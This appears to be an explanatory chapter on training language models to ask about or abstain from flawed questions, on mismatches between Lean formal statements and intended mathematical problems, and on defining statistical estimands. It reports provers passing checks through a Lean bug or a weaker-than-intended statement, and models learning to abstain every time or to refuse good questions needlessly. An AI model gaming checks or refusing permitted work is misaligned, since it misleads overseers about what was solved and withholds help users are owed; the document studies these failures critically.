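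Abstaining is often not the most helpful reply. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five kinds of reply different rewards. The table applies their scale to the earlier question about the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 metres.

| Reply | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing fact | How long is one side? | 1.0 |
| Answer conditionally | If one side is *w* metres, the area is *w*(10 − *w*) square metres. | 0.6 |
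| Abstain | There isn't enough information. | 0.3 |
| State an assumption and answer | Assuming it is a square, 25 square metres. | −0.3 |
| Answer without comment | 25 square metres. | −1.0 |

The order is debatable. A conditional answer lets the user finish the calculation alone, whereas a question makes them write back, and a clearly stated assumption may be what someone in a hurry needs. The scale does at least separate the two replies that contain "25 square metres", only one of which shows where the number came from.

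The researchers created training material by having a language model break good problems into steps and then remove or make vague one fact the solution depended on. They tested the trained model on 274 other flawed problems that people had checked, and averaged the values of its replies into a behaviour score. They also tested it on GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, to see whether it still solved good questions.

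| Training of Qwen3-8B | Behaviour score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 83.69% |
| Rewards for right answers only | 8.66 | 93.85% |
| Rewards for right answers and "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02% |
| Rewards for asking, conditioning or abstaining | 51.73 | 91.50% |

In the first two rows, rewarding only right answers made the model better at good problems and worse at bad ones, which appears to directly confirm Kalai's argument. A larger Qwen3 model showed the same pattern, but a Llama model's behaviour score rose slightly under the same training, from a very low base. Tong and colleagues also report a simpler score that counts only "I don't know" replies. After answer-only training, Qwen3-8B's score on this measure rose from 72.57 to 74.11 on one collection and from 45.77 to 52.11 on another, so answer-only rewards don't reliably suppress abstention, at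 least on that measure.

The last two rows are close, and Tong and colleagues concede that the comparison calls for caution because they used the same five categories for training and marking. Their model therefore learned what would score well. Their artificial gaps may also be tidier than the ones people leave in real questions. The GSM8K column may be better evidence for their method, which scored about 2 points below answer-only training, while the "I don't know" method scored almost 6 points below.

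The result depends on the proportion of bad questions in training. In a smaller experiment, Tong and colleagues spoiled 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the problems. The behaviour score rose from 28.28 to 43.79 and then 53.19, while the GSM8K score fell from 92.49 to 90.14 and then 82.10 per cent. Going from 30 to 50 per cent lowered the GSM8K score about three times as much as going from 10 to 30, and raised the behaviour score less.

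### Teaching a model when to give up

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), Arora, Liu and colleagues trained models on ordinary problems without marking any of them as unanswerable. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" an amount *c* between 0 and 1. Under this rule, answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than *c*. This is Kalai's rule on a different scale. With *t* = 0.75, Kalai's rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0, so *c* is the same as *t*.

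Training can fail even with a good scoring rule. When the researchers rewarded a model in this way with standard methods, it sometimes learned to give up every time. They studied the problem in a maze, where a program could head for a distant goal or a nearby safe square. The program soon went to the safe square every time if it was worth 0.3 points or more, but almost stopped going there if it was worth 0.1.

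The reason is that training of this kind learns from differences between attempts. Once a program gives up nearly every time, its attempts hardly differ, and it receives almost no signal that could lead it back towards the goal. Arora and colleagues therefore maximised a different quantity,

(1 − *c*) log(chance of success) + *c* log(1 − chance of error).

The logarithm of a number close to 0 is a large negative number, so the first term falls steeply as success becomes rare, which maintains the incentive to try.

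They then trained one model to work at five levels of caution, each selected by a sentence in the prompt. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the model made errors on 8.9 per cent of the problems at the most cautious level and 79.1 per cent at the boldest. Its share of right answers was only 3.1 points lower at the most cautious level. It can have got at most 20.9 per cent right at the boldest level, and so at most 17.8 per cent at the most cautious. At least a third of the answers it gave at the most cautious level were therefore still wrong, compared with nearly four-fifths at the boldest.

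AIME problems are hard but well-posed, so this result is about knowing when to give up. The training also helped somewhat with bad questions. On AbstentionBench, a combined score for rejecting unanswerable questions and not rejecting answerable ones rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. A comparable model without this training scored 0.590, so the trained model did better only at a sufficiently cautious setting.

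### Rejecting good questions

How cautious a model should be depends on how often people ask bad questions. The DeepSeek model that Gu and colleagues trained rejected 88.5 per cent of bad questions and 7.6 per cent of good ones. If 50 of every 1,000 questions are bad, the model will reject about 44 of the bad questions and 72 of the 950 good ones, so most of its rejections will be mistakes. Before training, it would have rejected none of the good questions but answered about 41 of the bad ones, compared with 6 after training.

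The training thus prevents 35 unsupported answers but causes 72 needless refusals. That trade is worth making for questions about drug doses but not for crossword clues. If half of the 1,000 questions were bad, the model would reject about 442 bad questions and 38 good ones, and almost everyone would accept that trade. Test collections often contain roughly equal numbers of good and bad questions, which makes needless refusals look like a smaller problem than they may be in ordinary use.

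How a model rejects a question matters too. If it needlessly asks how long one side of the rectangle is, the user loses a few seconds. A bare "I don't know" leaves the user without a next step, much as Answerer left Lek.

Published scores don't show how a particular model will handle a user's own questions, but a small paired test can. The user can take twenty real questions from their work, make a copy of each with one necessary fact removed or one false assumption added, and submit all forty in separate conversations without warning the model that some are flawed. The number of spoiled questions the model rejects should be compared with the number of originals it rejects. Its objections are worth heeding if it rejects eighteen spoiled questions and one original, but they don't help identify the bad questions if it rejects eighteen of each.

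## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

When researchers test language models on ill-posed questions, a person or another model usually marks the replies. In mathematics, a computer can mark replies exactly if someone first rewrites the question in a formal language. But the rewritten question may differ from the one mathematicians meant to ask, and the marking will not reveal the difference.

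### What Lean certifies

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own language. A user writes a formal statement, with hypotheses and a conclusion, and then a proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the hypotheses, theorems it has already accepted, or a few basic axioms. To pose a problem, a user writes only the statement and puts "sorry" where the proof should go. Others solve it by replacing "sorry" with a proof that the kernel accepts.

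The kernel's approval is very strong evidence that the formal statement is true, but it is no evidence that the statement expresses the intended problem. This distinction is the main theme of *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of machine-written mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives many examples from the problem sets that developers use to test automated provers. One problem asks for the smallest integer *n* such that 1/2 < *n*/9. The answer is 5, because 5/9 is more than a half and 4/9 is less. But the Lean version uses natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and Lean's division discards the remainder for these. So 1/2 is 0, and *n*/9 is also 0 until *n* reaches 9. Lean would therefore accept a proof that the answer is 9, and nobody could prove in Lean that it is 5.

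Software faults can also let a bad proof through. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug in the "apply?" command could make Lean report no errors in a theorem that the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean, relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but no update could let Lean detect that a statement differs from what its author meant, because the file does not record the author's intention.

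### Contradictory hypotheses

A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is provable whatever its conclusion. If the hypotheses imply both P and not-P, then "P or Q" follows from P for any Q. Not-P rules out the first half, so Q follows, even if Q is "two plus two makes five". Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. It is true only because nothing meets its hypotheses, just as "everyone passed" is true of a class with no students.

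An early version of CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, accidentally contained a vacuous theorem. The original problem, from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite periodic word in the letters *a* and *b* whose minimal period *N* is greater than 2^*n*, for a positive integer *n*. A finite word *U* is "ubiquitous" if *Ua*, *Ub*, *aU* and *bU* all appear in the infinite word. The task is to prove that there are at least *n* ubiquitous words.

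To express that *N* is the minimal period, the Lean version required that no number smaller than *N* is a period. But 0 is smaller than *N* and is a period by Lean's definition, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so no word could meet the requirement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce a model's proof that derives this contradiction in a few lines and concludes that *n* ubiquitous words exist, without using the definition of "ubiquitous". The same lines would prove that there are no ubiquitous words. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, and the fix was to exclude 0 from the requirement.

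### Why one divided by zero is zero

Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, defines 1/0 as 0. This doesn't make arithmetic contradictory, even though it looks like a mistake.

In Lean, a function from real numbers to real numbers must return a real number for every input, so it cannot return "undefined" or a warning value like floating-point arithmetic's "not a number". Mathlib gives division by zero an arbitrary value, 0, and adds the condition that the divisor isn't zero to the theorems that need it. Requiring a proof of that condition every time someone writes a fraction would make even simple formulas tedious to write. The familiar objection to 1/0 = 0 is that multiplying both sides by 0 gives 1 = 0. That step uses the rule (*a*/*b*) × *b* = *a*, which in Lean applies only when *b* is not 0. Other rules, such as (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *a*/*c* + *b*/*c*, hold for every *c* under this convention.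 Lean's users can therefore defend the convention as harmless, since Lean's division agrees with ordinary division wherever ordinary division has a value.

This defence works for proofs but not for statements. Ordinary notation implies that divisors aren't zero, but someone writing in Lean has to remember to add that condition. For example, the answer to "Is there a real number *x* with 1/*x* = 0?" is no in ordinary mathematics but yes in Lean, where *x* = 0 works.

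Mathlib has similar conventions for other operations. The square root of −1 is 0 in the real numbers, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. The subtraction convention reverses the answer to a problem in FormalMath, another collection. The problem compares the set M of all numbers *a*² + 1 with the set N of all numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive integers. The second formula equals (*b* − 2)² + 1, so N contains everything in M and also 1, which comes from *b* = 2. M is therefore a proper subset of N. In the Lean version, *b*² − 4*b* is 0 whenever *b* is 4 or less, so N starts at 5 and no longer contains 1 or 2. This makes N a proper subset of M, so the formal statement, that M is a proper subset of N, is false.

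*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, describes how a problem's meaning can depend on the answer supplied. If a Lean problem asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 without fixing the kind of number, Lean infers the kind from both sides of the equation, including the side the solver fills in. A solver can then correctly enter either 1 as a fraction or 0 as a natural number. The project prevents this by having whoever writes the problem declare the answer's kind of number in advance.

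Lean still can't tell whether an answer is informative. If the question is "What is the smallest *n* with this property?", a solver could define the answer as the smallest *n* with this property, and prove that it is correct. The paper leaves it to mathematicians to decide whether an answer means anything. (Its example of a value that someone might fill in is 42.)

### How often formal statements go wrong

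Formal Conjectures describes a collection of the same name, which Google DeepMind opened to the public in May 2025. The collection contains 7,559 statements in Lean. Of these, 1,642 are open research problems, 2,923 are already solved problems, and 2,994 are supporting statements, such as tests of definitions. Contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations, which are formal statements that did not express the intended meaning of the informal ones. The paper sorts them into three levels by where the fault arose.

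| Level | Type | What went wrong | Corrected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean read brackets or other notation differently from the author | 9 (3.1%) |
| Translation | Semantic | A Lean type or operation behaved unexpectedly | 103 (35.4%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The author left out a hypothesis or misplaced a phrase such as "for every" | 140 (48.1%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source omitted a condition that experts take for granted | 23 (7.9%) |
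| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as people copied it | 15 (5.2%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source itself was mistaken | 1 (0.3%) |

Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 cases, or 87 per cent. One was a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and those above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial fitted the definition. At the next level, the Lean version of a problem about sets of numbers up to *N* covered every *N*, although the problem was meant only for sufficiently large *N*, as specialists would assume.

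The 291 corrections cover only the errors people have found, so a random audit of 100 statements is a better guide to the error rate. The audit, which excluded open problems, found 14 statements that did not match their sources, and the paper treats that count as a minimum. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove and three were weaker than intended.

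Errors were more common in miniF2F, a set of 488 mostly competition problems that has been a standard test of automated provers for years. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements of more than half the problems. Sixteen were impossible to prove. Many others were too easy, for instance because the Lean version included the solution that contestants had to find.

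These discrepancies made the published scores misleading. One program that translates problems into Lean was reported to be about 97 per cent accurate, and one prover solved 70.8 per cent of the problems in Lean. If those figures were accurate and the failures unrelated, the two together should have solved nearly 69 per cent of the problems from their original wording. Ospanov and colleagues compared the final proofs with the original problems and found that the two had solved 34.8 per cent.

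Flawed statements can also make a prover look worse than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with proven defects, and two provers solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

### Erdős Problem 728

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, many of which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. Problem 728 concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where the factorial *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*. The question is whether the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can exceed any chosen multiple of log *n* when *a* and *b* are both larger than some fixed fraction of *n*.

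Taken literally, this is trivial. If *a* = *n*, the gap is *b*, and the condition is that *n*! × *b*! divides itself. With *a* = *n* = 10 and *b* = 1,000, the gap is 1,000, which is more than 400 times the natural logarithm of 10, and increasing *b* makes the gap larger.

The source left out an upper bound on the gap. The corrected Lean statement requires the gap to lie between two multiples of log *n*, and the fixed fraction to be small. For large *n* this rules out the trick, because *b* would have to be larger than a fixed fraction of *n* but smaller than a multiple of log *n*, which grows far more slowly. *Formal Conjectures* counts this as its only case of a mathematical error in a source.

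Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes a machine proof of a problem whose meaning was still in doubt. Kevin Barreto announced the proof on 4 January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had produced an informal argument, and Harmonic's system Aristotle had produced a Lean proof based on it. The proof settled one reading of the problem, but the wording on the website that listed it was vague, and nobody could be sure that Erdős had meant that reading. After discussion, people on the website's forum agreed to count the proof as a partial result and agreed on which version they would regard as the real problem.

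On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version. The reply was yes, and Aristotle produced a second formal proof on 6 January. It shows that, for any two multiples of log *n*, there are infinitely many examples whose gap lies between them. In these examples *a* and *b* are both close to half of *n*, so they don't use the trick of setting *a* = *n*.

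According to Sothanaphan, this was the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. That seems a fair description of the proof, but the forum had decided which question the proof had to answer. The kernel accepted both proofs, and its output did not distinguish the partial one from the complete one. Choosing a reading after seeing a proof can be a way to make the proof look better, but here the forum chose a reading that the existing proof did not settle.

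The achievement was also fairly modest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as open but minor, and says it was solved with known methods. On 11 January the mathematician Carl Pomerance said that modifying an argument he published in 2015 should give a similar result.

Problem 728 asks whether certain numbers exist, so leaving out a condition makes them easier to find. When a theorem is about everything that meets its hypotheses, an extra hypothesis makes it weaker, because there are fewer cases to prove. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean version of Problem 124 had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof still works without it.

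Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a less generous account, in which Aristotle exploited a formulation weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the fault until the system found a trivial proof. Both accounts can be true, because the Lean statement may have differed from Erdős's problem in other ways besides the extra hypothesis. Even if a proof never uses that hypothesis, the rest of the statement may still be wrong.

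Vague problems cause the same trouble without Lean. For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to screen 700 of Erdős's conjectures. They graded 200 candidate solutions and judged only 13 of them, or 6.5 per cent, to be meaningfully correct. A proof can be free of errors and still fail this standard if it settles a reading that Erdős didn't intend. The 6.5 per cent therefore understates how often the reasoning was sound, but it better measures how often Gemini solved the intended problem.

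### Testing a statement on easy cases

An author can catch many errors in a formal statement before anyone tries to solve the problem. It makes sense to start with the easiest test, proving a few simple cases with known answers. *Formal Conjectures* encourages this for every new definition, and more than a third of the collection consists of tests and other basic facts about definitions.

In the problem about infinite words with *n* = 1, the word *aabaab*… has a minimal period of 3. The one-letter word *a* is ubiquitous in it, because *aa*, *ab* and *ba* all appear. Someone who tried to prove in Lean that this word meets the hypotheses would get stuck on the requirement that 0 is not a period. It is important to test the hypotheses as well as the conclusion, because someone who proved only that *a* is ubiquitous would succeed and miss the error.

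This test misses any case that the author doesn't think of. Errors often occur in edge cases, such as zero or an empty set, but people tend to choose more typical examples.

### Trying to disprove it

The next test is to look for a counterexample. In another CombiBench problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to show that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version did not require the 997 points to be different. If they are all in the same place, there is only one red point, so that version was false.

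Programs can do much of this checking. The counterexample checker that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and the maintainers report that its results mostly reveal misformalizations.

Failing to disprove a formal statement is only weak evidence that it says what was meant, especially if the problem is hard. It is no evidence against the statement being vacuous or too weak, because such a statement is true and can't be disproved. It therefore also helps to look for a trivial proof. Anyone who had tried setting *a* = *n* in Problem 728 would have found one within minutes. When a problem that has been open for decades has such an easy proof, the most likely explanation is that the statement doesn't capture the intended problem.

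### Looking for unused or contradictory hypotheses

A search for counterexamples can't detect a vacuous statement, so vacuity needs a separate test. The simplest is to try to prove the opposite conclusion from the same hypotheses. If the original conclusion and its opposite can both be proved, the hypotheses contradict each other. A program can also try to derive a contradiction directly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker does this with Lean's automatic methods, which can easily find that *x* < 0 conflicts with *x* > 0 but may miss a contradiction that takes ingenuity to derive.

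Unused parts of a statement are another clue. A Lean version of a 2024 US olympiad problem introduces a number *n* that appears nowhere else. This might be a harmless leftover, or the author might have forgotten a condition on *n*. A finished proof can give the same clue if it doesn't use one of the hypotheses, as happened with Problem 124.

The checkers produced 4,833 warnings for 13 versions of five collections, which overlap considerably. Only 398 came with a certificate that a computer can verify, such as a counterexample. The others concern things like division without a condition on the divisor, and they need further checking. The researchers reviewed 55 of these warnings from one collection and found 42 real problems and 13 false alarms.

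None of these checks would have found the fault in Problem 728, whose hypotheses were consistent and all in use.

### Translating it back into words

Someone who hasn't seen the original problem can translate the Lean statement into ordinary language, and others can then compare the translation with the original. This is a good way to find missing parts. In a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to prove an inequality about the side lengths of a triangle and determine when equality holds. A widely used Lean version contains only the inequality, and a translation would make the omission obvious.

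However, a translator who guesses the author's intention can accidentally hide an error. "No number smaller than *N* is a period" sounds like a clumsy way of saying that *N* is the minimal period, so a helpful translator might write that instead. The translation would then match the original, and the problem with 0 would be hidden.

Language models can do both the translating and the comparing, but not reliably. Ospanov and colleagues examined a translation program called Herald, which could attempt each problem up to 128 times. An automated judge that relied on translating back passed its statements for 97.5 per cent of the problems in miniF2F's test half, while human experts accepted 62.7 per cent. With only one attempt per problem, a language model passed 49.6 per cent and the human experts 55.3 per cent, so automated judges reject good translations as well as accepting bad ones. With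 128 attempts, a program is likely to produce something the judge will pass, whether or not it is right. A learning system can exploit a faulty reward function in much the same way.

Translating back also cannot detect a fault in the source. The original Lean version of Problem 728 would have translated back almost perfectly into the website's wording.

### Having an expert read it

The last check is to have someone who knows both Lean and the subject read the statement. Only such a reader is likely to notice that the source itself asks for something trivial. It helps if the reader didn't write the statement and reviews it before anyone spends time on a proof. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system for turning research papers into Lean, uses a separate language model for this review. The model compares the target theorem with its prose description and its Lean version,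 and it can report mismatches but not edit anything. The system produced complete Lean proofs of all seven target theorems in two papers, but the researchers did not report results without the reviewer, so it's unclear how much the reviewer contributed.

Expert reviewers also miss mistakes. People with the relevant knowledge review every contribution to Formal Conjectures, and the project has still needed hundreds of corrections.

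A check can also report a fault where there is none. One exercise in ProofNet, a collection of textbook problems, concerns a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space V. It asks for a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional" but is still true. Every subspace of a vector space has a complement, even in infinite dimensions, if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's users normally do. A complement of the null space is exactly the U that the exercise asks for, so any proof of the more general Lean version also solves the exercise. Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless present the omission as a serious defect and say that the theorem needs the condition. A reader can find such a difference by comparing the wording, but has to do the mathematics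 to learn whether it matters.

Language models can help choose what experts should read. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the labelled errors, but only 24 per cent of its alarms were correct. The model could be a useful first filter if experts have time to check the false alarms.

Agreeing on the statement before anyone has a proof also helps, because nobody can then adjust it to fit the proof. When OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, its Lean proof used the statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical changes. Readers could therefore see which two of the official prize problem's four alternatives the proof claimed to settle.

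### How failed formalizations improve questions

*Formal Conjectures* argues that these failures have also improved the original questions, so formalizing mathematics does more than add a new source of error. Its main example is Problem 978, which concerns a polynomial *f* of degree *k* with whole-number coefficients. The problem originally asked whether infinitely many of the values *f*(*n*) are "(*k* − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides them.

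Several attempts to write this problem in Lean showed that it needed more conditions. If *k* is 3, then *k* − 2 is 1, and a value qualifies only if no prime divides it. The only such values are 1 and −1, and a polynomial of degree 3 can take them only a few times, so the answer would trivially be no. The answer would also be no if some prime to the power *k* − 2 divided every value of the polynomial. The revised problem excludes both cases and also requires that *k* is not a power of two.

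Another case, Problem 918, concerns infinite graphs. One of Erdős's papers required a certain quantity to be at most a particular infinite number, while the wording in another implied that it was exactly that number. The difference became clear only after AlphaProof and commenters on the website found trivial solutions to different versions of the problem. Bloom now regularly adjusts the wording of problems on his site in response to such discoveries.

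The reply is sound, but it applies to only 39 of the 291 corrected cases (about 13 per cent), which arose because a source was vague or wrong. The others were mistakes in the Lean versions, and correcting them did not change the original questions.

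## Defining the quantity before measuring it

A mathematician who mistranslates a problem into Lean can end up with a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Statisticians make a similar mistake when they correctly calculate a figure their client didn't need. Statistics students learn about two kinds of error, detecting an effect that doesn't exist and missing one that does. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem".

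### Errors of the third kind

Allyn Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took most of his examples from his own experience. In one, an engineer showed a statistician 19 particle sizes, from 0.7 to 25.6, and asked for the mean and variance of all the particles. He explained that his method couldn't detect anything smaller. The busy statistician gave him a paper on samples with one end cut off, which was a good answer to the question he had asked. But the engineer had mixed his material into a liquid and measured the percentage still suspended at different times. Larger particles sink faster, so each time corresponded to a diameter. The 19 sizes were these diameters, not a sample of particles, and his real data were the percentages. The mean of the diameters would have depended on when he chose to take his readings.

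The engineer discovered the problem by luck, when one of his intermediate results fell outside the range of a table in the paper. He checked his arithmetic, found no errors and went back to the statistician.

In another of Kimball's examples, a geneticist wanted to compare the mutations caused by gamma rays and by neutrons. His neutron source also gave off gamma rays, which made up about 7 per cent of the dose. He corrected for this by reducing the neutron doses by 7 per cent, but he still counted the mutations those gamma rays caused. If a unit of neutrons causes *n* mutations and a unit of gamma rays causes *g*, a total dose *w* causes 0.93*wn* + 0.07*wg*. Dividing by the corrected dose of 0.93*w* gives *n* + 0.075*g* rather than the *n* he wanted. The newly qualified statistician he consulted fitted a line to the corrected figures without asking about the correction. A later analysis estimated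 both effects together from the uncorrected doses.

Kimball attributed these errors to poor communication. Researchers may think that a statistician won't understand the whole problem, or may not want to take up much of his time, and the statistician may not ask about it. Kimball also observed that people learn only of the errors that somebody corrects, so nobody knows how common the others are.

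Five years later, the American statistician John Tukey (1962) wrote in *The Future of Data Analysis* that an approximate answer to the right question, even if that question is vague, is better than "an exact answer to the wrong question, which can always be made precise". Peng (2019), in *Tukey, Design Thinking, and Better Questions*, calls this probably the paper's most famous line. An article in Significance, a statistics magazine, connects it with a remark attributed to the statistician George Box, that the step from the real problem to a statistical one is the "big approximation" and any approximation made in solving the statistical problem is the small one.

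People usually check the small approximation more carefully, because there are formulas for its error. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* accuses many statisticians of replacing a researcher's question with one that is easier to handle mathematically. Engineers can do the same when they train a learning system on a convenient proxy for what they want. But the paper points out that standard methods can handle some of its examples, so the right question isn't always harder to answer than the wrong one.

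### How to write an estimand

In statistics, a study's *estimand* is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. For the courier's five parcels, the estimand might be their mean weight. The rule "add the weights and divide by five" is the estimator, and 4 kilograms is the estimate. A complete estimand specifies the population, the quantity to measure in it, what to compare that quantity with, and the conditions under which the comparison holds.

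Take the question "Does this drug lower blood pressure?" One estimand is the average difference in blood pressure after twelve weeks between prescribing the drug to all adults with high blood pressure and prescribing them all a placebo, whether or not they keep taking it. Suppose the drug lowers pressure by 10 points in anyone who keeps taking it, but half the patients stop early and get no benefit. Prescribing the drug then lowers the average by 5 points, though the average would have fallen by 10 if everyone had kept taking it. Both figures are correct, but a doctor deciding what to prescribe may want the first, while a chemist comparing two molecules may want the second. Since 2019, international guidance on drug trials has asked researchers to decide in advance how they will handle events such as patients stopping treatment early.

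Changing the comparison can change the answer. In a country where everyone eats the same food, genes might explain nearly all the differences in weight between inhabitants, while a change in the food might explain why they are all heavier than their grandparents were. A study of why some inhabitants are heavier than others would do little to explain why the whole country gained weight. Schwartz and Carpenter call confusing these two questions a type III error, another name for Kimball's error of the third kind, and illustrate it with obesity, homelessness and infant mortality.

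A good test of an estimand is to imagine having perfect data, including what would have happened to each person in other circumstances. If two competent analysts could still calculate different numbers, they are answering different questions. Otherwise, their present disagreement is about method.

### How many Americans obesity kills

"How many Americans does obesity kill each year?" sounds as if official records could answer it. In 2004 Ali Mokdad and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, estimated that poor diet and physical inactivity had caused about 400,000 deaths in 2000. The next year they corrected errors in their calculation and reduced the estimate to 365,000. A few months later, Katherine Flegal and colleagues, also at the CDC, estimated that obesity had caused about 112,000 deaths in 2000.

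The reduction from 400,000 to 365,000 was purely a correction, since the question stayed the same. The 365,000 and 112,000 figures differ partly because Flegal's team used more recent surveys and let the extra risk vary with age. But the two teams also counted different things. Poor diet and inactivity can kill thin people, and Mokdad's total included deaths attributed to being overweight as well as to obesity. Flegal's 112,000 covers only obesity, defined as a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a person 1.75 metres tall reaches 30 at about 92 kilograms.

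Flegal's own results show how much the choice of question matters. Her team compared each group with people of normal weight, whose BMI is between 18.5 and 25. Among people who were overweight but not obese, with a BMI from 25 to 30, it found about 86,000 fewer deaths than expected at normal weight. Subtracting these from the 112,000 deaths attributed to obesity alone leaves only about 26,000 for all weight above normal. Both figures come from the same people and method, and better data would not make them equal.

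Estimates of this kind are also sensitive to method, as a simplified calculation shows. Let *p* be the share of the population that is obese and *R* the ratio of obese people's death rate to everyone else's. If the others die at a rate *m*, the overall rate is

(1 − *p*)*m* + *pRm* = *m*(1 + *p*(*R* − 1)).

If obese people died at the same rate as everyone else, it would be *m*. The share of deaths attributed to obesity is therefore

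*p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1)).

About 2.4 million Americans died in 2000, and about 30 per cent of adults were obese. If the death rate among obese adults is *R* = 1.2 times that of other adults, the share of deaths attributed to obesity is 0.06/1.06, or 5.7 per cent, which is about 136,000 deaths. If *R* is 1.3, the total is about 198,000. Raising *R* by 0.1 therefore adds more than 60,000 deaths, and estimates of *R* can easily differ by that much between studies. Smokers, for example, tend to be thin and to die early, and serious illness makes people lose weight before it kills them. Both make thinness look more dangerous than it is, so the estimate depends on how researchers adjust for them.

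The word "kill" causes a different problem because everyone dies eventually. The calculation therefore counts deaths that happened earlier than they otherwise would have. A woman who dies forty years early and a man who dies a month early each add one to the total. Years of life lost might be a better measure of how much harm obesity does.

| Part of the estimand | What the question leaves open | A possible choice |
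|---|---|---|
| Population | Which people and which year | American adults in 2000 |
| Quantity | Deaths or years of life lost | Deaths during the year |
| Comparison | What obese people's weight would otherwise be | A BMI from 18.5 to 25 |
| Conditions | How and when their weight would have changed | Usually not stated |

### Whether obesity has a definite effect

In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) argue that studies of obesity and mortality fail because they don't specify how people's weight would change, even though different ways of reaching the same BMI can have different effects on survival.

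They describe the problem as a violation of a condition called consistency. Researchers estimate what would happen to people if they had a BMI of 24 by recording what happens to people who do. This works only if "having a BMI of 24" describes one treatment, but a person might reach 24 by exercising, eating less, having surgery or taking up smoking.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people have a BMI of 32 and could all get down to 24. Over ten years, exercise would prevent 30 deaths among them, eating less would prevent 20, and smoking would cause 40 extra deaths. Now suppose that a study compares them with similar people whose BMI is already 24, of whom 50 per cent got there by exercise, 30 per cent by eating less and 20 per cent by smoking. The apparent benefit of the lower weight is

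0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 13 deaths prevented.

If the shares were 30, 30 and 40 per cent, the result would be −1, and thinness would seem slightly harmful. The 13 is a real average, but of a mixture of methods that nobody chose and no health programme would produce. Researchers normally adjust for smoking, but exercise and eating less still have different effects, and there are many other ways to be thin, most of them unrecorded.

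The method doesn't have to be feasible for this argument to hold. A pill that removed the extra fat overnight would make the question definite, if somebody specified what else the pill did. The description of a method also doesn't have to include every detail. "Exercise" could mean running or swimming, but the difference doesn't matter if both have the same effect on survival.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, thinks Hernán and Taubman go too far. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he takes them to imply that even "obesity-related medical costs" is an undefined notion, and that people should instead discuss the effects of things they can change, such as drinking soda. He replies that something can have consequences even if nobody can manipulate it. In his theory, a causal model contains a rule for how each variable responds to the others. The effect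 of obesity is how mortality changes when we set a different level of obesity in the model and leave the other rules alone, so we can define the effect without naming a diet or an operation.

The invented figures show what Pearl's definition adds. Suppose that going from a BMI of 32 to 24 prevents 25 deaths by itself. Exercise prevents another 5 in other ways, such as by strengthening the heart, for a total of 30. Eating less causes 5 deaths through poor nutrition, which reduces the total to 20. Smoking causes 65 through its other effects, so the net result is 40 extra deaths. The weight loss itself prevents the same 25 deaths under all three methods. Someone who knew that number could predict the result of a new programme by adding the programme's side effects, without waiting ten years for a trial.

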